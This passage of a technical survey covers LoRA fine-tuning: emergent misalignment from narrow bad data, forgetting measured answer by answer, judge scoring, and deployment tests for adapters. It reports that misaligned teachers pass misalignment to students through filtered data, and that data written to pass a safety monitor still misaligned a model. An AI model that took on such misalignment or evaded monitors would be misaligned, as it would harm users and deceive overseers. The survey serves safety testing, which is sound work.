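Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability, because a less capable model gives more wrong answers, and some of the tests count those as bad behaviour. The researchers also used the same learning rate throughout and trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Since the best learning rate differs between models, the same settings may have changed some models much more than others.

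Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture limited what LoRA could do. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapters did not modify the part that combines information across the text in the other 48. This may not be the full explanation, because the adapters did cover the feed-forward matrices in every layer, and a single rank-1 adapter has been enough to change other models. Full fine-tuning would help show whether the model is resistant or the adapters missed the relevant weights.

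### Stopping before the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions of each model saved during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, at least one version had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not significantly worse than the secure-code model. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other, before its misalignment became detectable.

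This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment grows as training loss falls. Both can be true, because after the model has mastered the task, the loss can keep falling as the model becomes more certain of the exact wording of the training answers.

Early stopping is promising, but these numbers may overstate how well it works. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same test to choose the safe versions and to show that they were safe, and a small increase in misalignment might not be statistically significant. Lowering the learning rate is another option. For GPT-4o, cutting it to 3% of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

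### How the judge and the questions change the rate

Most studies ask a language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The scoring models tend to give round numbers, so many answers score exactly 30 for alignment. Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a model trained on bad legal advice and found a misalignment rate of 26.9% if a score of 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned.

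A better method averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives 30 a probability of 0.6 and 20 a probability of 0.4, the answer scores 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Few averages fall exactly on the cutoff, and the rate for the legal model was 32.7% under either rule. The choice of judge still matters. For the model trained on unusual tastes in art, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and how the cutoff was treated.

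Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons of rates from different studies. In Askin and colleagues' study, a person agreed with the judge on 88 to 96% of answers, depending on the task, and a second judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the first judge's.

The usual eight questions can also miss a change completely. Domingues and colleagues found that adapters trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Across all 104 adapters, the rate on the eight questions predicted the overall amount of misalignment well (rank correlation 0.84) but its kind poorly. Two adapters with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 in their shift in at least one behaviour, about four times the difference expected from chance.

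### Can more training undo it?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether emergent misalignment and its reversal are robust. They wrote safe answers to match 6,000 risky ones about money, then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, the safe answers, and the risky answers again. They ran this sequence once with a single rank-1 adapter and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

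Training on risky answers misaligned the model at both ranks. When the safe answers used next were much longer than the risky ones, the model seemed to recover after only about 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky answers did not misalign it again. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky answers misaligned the model again.

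These results cast doubt on claims of a quick and lasting cure, but the misalignment appeared as expected. The study covered only one model and mainly financial advice. Askin and colleagues found that training with good answers on almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever bad data had caused it. So further training can reverse the misalignment, but it may take longer than it first seemed and may not protect the model from bad data later.

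Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the adapter's weights. Turner and colleagues had reported that the weights changed direction sharply as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn about 200 steps into the first round, but misalignment did not rise at the same time, and they found no consistent sign in later rounds. Watching the weights is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing the model's answers.

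### Misalignment from harmless-looking data

Training data can pass on misalignment even if it contains no bad answers. Askin and colleagues misaligned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. They compared training the student to imitate the teacher's answers, training it to match all the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token in those answers, and having the teacher score each token of answers the student wrote itself. Before training the student on the teacher's answers to everyday prompts, they removed any answers that another model judged misaligned.

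The table gives average misalignment rates in percent. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training method | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Match the teacher's probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Student's own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2 | 24.5 |

On-policy data gave no protection here, although it often reduced forgetting in the experiments described earlier, because the teacher's scores passed on the misalignment. In a similar test on Qwen3-14B, removing the student's own bad answers before each update made no difference. Mathematics problems passed on much less misalignment than everyday prompts, even though there were about six times as many of them. The teacher and student came from the same starting model, so the results apply most directly to developers who train a new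 version of a model on the output of an older one.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that data written to pass a safety monitor could still misalign a small research model. Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as screen its data.

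## How to test an adapter before it is deployed

The most informative way to test an adapter is to ask the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same questions and compare their answers one by one. An average score can miss a lot of damage, because questions the model newly gets right offset those it now gets wrong. Testing also has to cover tasks other than the target task. It should be done on the exact version that users will get, because merging or serving an adapter can weaken or even cancel its effect.

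### Lost and gained answers

A paired comparison keeps everything the same except the adapter. Both models get the same questions, prompt, length limit and decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. An answer is lost if the starting model gets it right and the fine-tuned model gets it wrong, and gained if the reverse happens. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number gained and the number lost, so it doesn't show how many of each there were.

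In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, for example, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on four unrelated tasks. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with 3.56% of answers changing from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

Some of these changes are luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still guess it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one, so a model with accuracy a is right by luck on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. The share of answers lost by chance is approximately

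(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The formula for answers gained by chance gives the same number. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from both counts.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The starting model gets 70% right and the fine-tuned model gets 69%, with 110 answers lost and 100 gained. Chance accounts for 0.30/3 × 0.31 = 0.031, or 3.1 points, which leaves 7.9% lost and 6.9% gained. By the same assumptions, the starting model really knew 60% of the answers and guessed another 10%, so it lost about 13% of what it knew. (The paper's own example, a drop from 80% to 70%, gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

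McNemar's test checks whether the drop in accuracy could be chance. If the adapter made no difference on average, each of the 210 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The expected number of losses would be 105, with a standard deviation of √210/2 ≈ 7.2, so 110 is well within the normal range. The usual form of the statistic is

(lost − gained)²/(lost + gained) = 100/210 ≈ 0.48

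A result above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level. This one is far below that, so the net drop is not significant, although about a fifth of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

An adapter may still be harmful even if the test finds no significant change in accuracy. Here, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8. Pairing the questions also helps, because treating the two scores as separate samples would widen the margin of error from 2.8 points to 4.0. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 8,000 questions.

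### Running the starting model against itself

The chance correction makes the strong assumption that guesses before and after training are independent. It also multiplies the number of lucky answers by the fine-tuned model's overall error rate, although the model is much more likely than average to miss questions it guessed at before. In the example, suppose fine-tuning changed nothing and the model guessed again on the 400 questions it didn't know. It would lose 75 of its 100 lucky answers and gain 75 others. If it repeated its old guesses instead, it would lose none. The correction of 3.1 points is therefore rough, and the true number could be anywhere from zero to 7.5.

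Rerunning the starting model measures this noise. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half. On a test with 200 such questions, about 50 answers would change from right to wrong between two runs of the same model, and about 50 from wrong to right. If 60 answers change from right to wrong when the starting model is rerun, and 110 do with the fine-tuned model, only the extra 50 or so are evidence of damage.

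Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the randomness of sampling. But small rounding differences between machines can still change an answer, and the deployed model may not use greedy decoding. If there is time, it is better to sample several answers per question from both models, because this shows which questions the adapted model answers less reliably.

Rerunning the starting model can also reveal differences in the test setup. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and tested it on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. NVIDIA reports a score of 60.7% for the starting model, but it scored 63.3% in the researchers' setup. Their best fine-tuned version scored 69.1%, which is 8.4 points above the published score and 5.8 above the rerun.

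Someone should also read a sample of the lost answers. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on programming solutions sometimes gave a number when the test expected a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. The answer-extraction software could mark these responses wrong even if their content was correct. Scoring by the model's first token is faster but has a similar problem. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the answer implied by the first token differed from the answer the model wrote on up to a fifth of prompts.

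Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved mathematics. Training plain pretrained models on worked reasoning produced larger gains in mathematics and logic. In models already tuned to follow instructions, a small amount of reasoning data changed little, and larger amounts had mixed effects. The study tested whole training pipelines run by large developers, so its results are weak evidence of how much a single LoRA adapter forgets.

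### When the model under the adapter is replaced

Lost answers also matter when a developer releases a new version of the starting model and users retrain their adapters on it. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *MUSCLE*, using rank-128 LoRA adapters. For each task, they trained one adapter on the old model and another on the new one, with the same data and settings. They then tried to reduce the number of lost answers by training the new adapter further, as a "compatibility adapter". It learns to match the new model's probabilities on the training tokens it predicts correctly, and the old model's probabilities on the rest.

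The table shows the results of replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2, both with 7 billion parameters. PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. All figures are percentages, and lost answers are a share of all questions.

| Task | Accuracy, Llama 1 | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Lost | Accuracy, compatibility adapter | Lost, compatibility adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
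| HellaSwag | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 79.5 | 6.1 |
| PIQA | 74.9 | 74.8 | 11.6 | 79.3 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | 24.5 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 36.7 | 7.6 |

Accuracy on HellaSwag barely changed, but one answer in ten went from right to wrong. Retraining alone may explain some of these errors, since two adapters trained on the same model with different random seeds would also disagree on some questions. A useful control would be to retrain the adapter on Llama 1 with a different seed and count how many answers go from right to wrong.

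Part of the compatibility adapter's benefit comes from its higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes overall has fewer chances to lose answers the old model got right. If lost answers had stayed the same share of all wrong answers on HellaSwag, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced them to about 7.8%. Only the further drop to 6.1% shows better agreement with the old model.

Free text is harder to score this way. Echterhoff and colleagues counted a summary as worse if its word overlap with the reference dropped at all. By that measure, 49% of summaries got worse even though the average score rose slightly, but about half would get worse if scores moved up and down at random. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on pairs of better and worse answers, then used models as judges instead of measuring word overlap. On one dataset, the share of answers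 that had become worse was 24%, 40% or 56%, depending on which of three models was the judge.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which individual answers would get worse when one model replaces another. No single measure worked best on every task. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, also including the difference between the two models' probabilities often helped. They also built a prototype that sends risky questions back to the old model. This would take little extra memory with an unmerged adapter, because the starting model is already loaded, but the study tested only updates of whole models.

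### A test plan

No single test detects all the kinds of damage described so far. The table lists a reasonable minimum set of tests, with what each can find and what it would miss.

| Test | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target task, against a well-prompted starting model | An adapter that adds little or nothing | Damage to anything else |
| Unrelated abilities, question by question | Forgetting, even when gains offset it | Abilities outside the chosen tests |
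| Loss on general text | Broad damage from an update that is too strong | A change in the few words that decide an answer |
| Coherence of free text | A model that answers everything in its training format | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Harmful requests | Weaker refusals | Harm that nobody asked for |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | Excessive refusals | Weaker refusals |
| Open-ended questions | Emergent misalignment | Rare behaviour, or behaviour that needs a trigger |
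| Several seeds and checkpoints | A recipe that works only sometimes | Faults that every run shares |

On the target task, the starting model should be tested with a good prompt that includes clear instructions and a few worked examples. If it scores 60% with a bare question and 72% with a good prompt, and the adapter scores 74%, the adapter adds two percentage points rather than fourteen. Running both models with an identical prompt is still useful because it isolates the effect of training, but the decision to deploy should depend on how they compare when each uses its best prompt.

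Tests of unrelated abilities should cover subjects close to the target task, subjects far from it and anything else users depend on. The final test should use different benchmarks from those the developer used to choose replay data or a learning rate. Cho and colleagues kept four tasks out of their replay data for this reason. With one replay task, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 4.0 points on the four held-out tasks, compared with 4.3 without replay. With four replay tasks, it gained slightly.

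**General text and coherence.** The loss on general text is easy to measure and needs no answer key, but it may not match task scores, as the TinyLlama experiment showed. To check coherence, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compute the perplexity of the answers. High values helped them find models that replied to everything with a single letter or word. Highly repetitive text can have low perplexity, so a person still needs to read a few dozen answers. The coherence check should come before the safety tests, because automatic judges can misclassify incoherent answers as harmful.

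Testing refusals in both directions requires unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. XSTest, a public benchmark, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe ones, so their results can't show whether a model also refuses safe prompts. Other tests can have a similar gap. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained LoRA adapters to make two models ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". The models followed wrong hints less often, but they also followed correct hints less often, by about as much or more. A test with only wrong hints would have missed the drop for correct hints.

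A small number of clean answers to open-ended questions is weak evidence that a model rarely gives bad ones. If a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 answers will include no bad ones. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean answers, and the result applies only to questions like those in the test. The questions should therefore cover many subjects and include some that resemble the training data, since the eight usual questions missed the discrimination that fine-tuning on insecure code produced.

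*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeats each training run with five random seeds. The ranges of results overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model could have reached a different conclusion. As a control, the study also trained the model on its own answers to the dataset's questions. Safety fell far less than it did with the dataset's original answers, so most of the damage came from the new content rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

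Different kinds of damage can peak at different times. Stopping early limited emergent misalignment in some models, but in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs harmfulness was usually highest after the first or second pass through the training data. Developers therefore have to run the safety tests on the checkpoint they plan to deploy. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also inflates its score, so the final scores should come from questions that weren't used to choose it.

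The developer should write down the largest acceptable loss on each test before seeing any results. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless adapter has a 64% chance of failing at least one, and the developer may be tempted to explain away whichever one fails. A useful rule is to require the whole confidence interval for the loss to stay within that limit. The adapter in the worked example could have lost up to 3.8 points, so it would fail a limit of 2 points. It might be harmless, but 1,000 questions aren't enough to show it. Some losses need a stricter rule than a limit on the average. For example, a firm might keep a list of questions that the model must never get wrong.

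### Merging can erase the adapter

Test results from the training computer may not apply to the model that users get. Merging stores W + γBA in the number format of the original weights, so each sum is rounded to the nearest value that format can represent. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. If a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1 and that part of the update is lost. If the adapter adds 0.005, the stored weight becomes 1.0078. The gaps are smaller for smaller weights, so whether an update is lost depends on its size relative to the weight.

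Sandha and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on their 120-billion-parameter model. The typical change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring BF16 values, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed after merging into BF16. The update kept about 34% of its size. Its direction also changed, because rounding keeps changes that are large relative to their weights, regardless of how much they matter for the task. The cosine similarity between the intended and surviving updates was 0.26. When they merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed version of the model, which stores weights in 8 or 4 bits, only 7% of the update survived.

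An ordinary LoRA adapter merged into BF16 scored 63.5% on Terminal-Bench, almost the same as the starting model's 63.3%. The version that scored 69.1%, about five more of the 89 tasks, was trained with a different method, which rounds the weights at every step so that the loss reflects the model users will get. This is good evidence that training on the rounded weights helps, but the comparison doesn't include the ordinary adapter's score before merging, so it doesn't show how much the merge lowered that score.

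Merging an adapter into BF16 weights loses a larger share of the update when the update is small. Early in training, only 7% of the update remained after merging. Lowering the learning rate or γ to prevent forgetting can therefore produce an adapter that works well on its own but has almost no effect once merged.

*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured loss from merging an adapter. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, was 93.0% accurate with the adapter kept separate and 55.6% accurate after a simple merge into the 4-bit weights. The weights were in NVFP4, a format that stores each weight as a code (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign) multiplied by a scale that 16 weights share. If the scale is 0.01, the closest values to 0.03 are 0.02 and 0.04. An adapter that adds 0.004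 to a weight of 0.03 makes it 0.034, which rounds back to 0.03. Software that minimises the rounding error therefore tends to restore the starting model.

Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page for its adapter library tells users to expect "small deviations" after merging quantised (compressed) weights. The changes can be small, but they can also be much larger, such as a loss of 37 points. Merging also changed results without 4-bit weights. Gupta, Zhang and Jin merged 51 adapted checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into BF16, and 48 changed by more than the researchers' preset tolerance.

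There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- Keep the adapter separate. In one test by Li and colleagues, this made reading the prompt 5.6% slower and generating text 24% slower.
- Convert the 4-bit weights to a finer format before merging, as the documentation quoted in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, recommends. This gives up the memory savings, and compressing the result again can bring the loss back.
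- Round the weights during training, so that the model learns with the values it will have after merging. In Li and colleagues' tests, this kept the loss from merging to at most 0.2 points, but the software that merges must use the same rounding rule as the training.
- Train only the scales and leave the codes alone. This is Li and colleagues' own method, and merging then changes nothing as long as the format stays the same.

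### Other faults between training and use

Serving software can apply an adapter incorrectly even when the adapter is kept separate from the base model. On a smaller model from the same family, Sandha and colleagues found that rounding during serving reduced an unmerged adapter to 40–50% of its intended strength. In another case, the software skipped 80 of an adapter's 232 modules and gave no error.

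It is also easy to get the scaling wrong. With α = 16 and rank 64, the scaling factor γ is 0.25 if the software divides α by the rank and 2 if it divides α by the square root of the rank. Hugging Face's *LoRA* explains that a single setting switches between the two. According to the troubleshooting page, if an older version of the library doesn't recognise an entry in an adapter's settings file, users can delete the entry to make the file load, but the results will be wrong unless the entry had its default value. Deleting the square-root setting in this example would leave the adapter at an eighth of its intended strength.

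The troubleshooting page lists other faults that can let a model run but give bad results. A classifier may load with random weights in its final layer because nobody saved the trained ones. An adapter can also be merged into some layers but not others, which the library reports as "irregular".

A chat template is the code that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. Templates cause trouble because they are easy to overlook. If the template differs between training and use, the model gets input unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. A template can also remove text. The default template for the model Sandha and colleagues used deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, but they kept that reasoning in their tests. This may explain why their starting model scored 2.6 points higher than NVIDIA reports, although the two setups may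 have differed in other ways.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models that had been trained on a larger model's answers. The tests used the full chat template, the template with some markers removed, and no template. The models had become less safe both with and without the template, but the size of the loss varied. A safety score measured with one template is therefore a poor estimate of the score with another.

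A new starting model needs a new adapter and a complete set of tests. The correction γBA fits the weights it was trained with, but the old adapter can load into a new version without an error if the matrices have the same shape. *MUSCLE* retrained every adapter, so it doesn't measure the effect of reusing an old one. The mislabelled Llama 3 adapter in the earlier merging experiment shows that a mismatch can do real damage. Recording a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for the starting model, the adapter and the template makes an unannounced change easy to spot.

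One quick test catches many of these faults. The developer runs the same few hundred prompts through the training software with the adapter on, through the starting model, and through the finished service. The service's token probabilities should closely match those from the training software and differ from the starting model's. If they match the starting model's instead, the adapter is having no effect. The developer should enter the prompts as ordinary conversations so that the comparison includes the chat template. The full test plan should also run on the finished service, because this test doesn't measure the adapter's quality and small differences in probability can still change answers.

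### What the weights alone can reveal

A developer can check an adapter without test questions by counting intruder dimensions, the strong new directions described earlier, or by using Xie and Alanwar's formula to estimate whether the adapter is strong enough to create them. These checks help developers choose which of many adapters to test first and spot a learning rate that was far too high. But a model can forget a great deal without having any intruder dimensions.

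Hugging Face's library now includes a function that shrinks intruder dimensions in a trained adapter. According to its manual, this also removes some of what the adapter learned, and the default settings may not suit every model, so it is best to have a benchmark ready to measure the effect.

Subtracting the original weight matrix from the merged one gives the update that survived the merge, and comparing this with the adapter's intended update, γBA, shows how much rounding removed. If the difference between the two matrices is zero, the merge has erased the adapter's update to that matrix. A nonzero difference doesn't establish how well the merged model will perform. Sandha and colleagues' ordinary and improved adapters both kept 34% of their updates, with the same cosine similarity (0.26) and the same overall change to the weights, but they scored 63.5% and 69.1%.

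A spectral check can be a reason to reject an adapter or look at it more closely, but not a reason to approve one. It can't detect a wrong template or show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment by shifting the model's activations along a single direction, and the strength of that direction doesn't show whether it leads to better answers or malicious ones.
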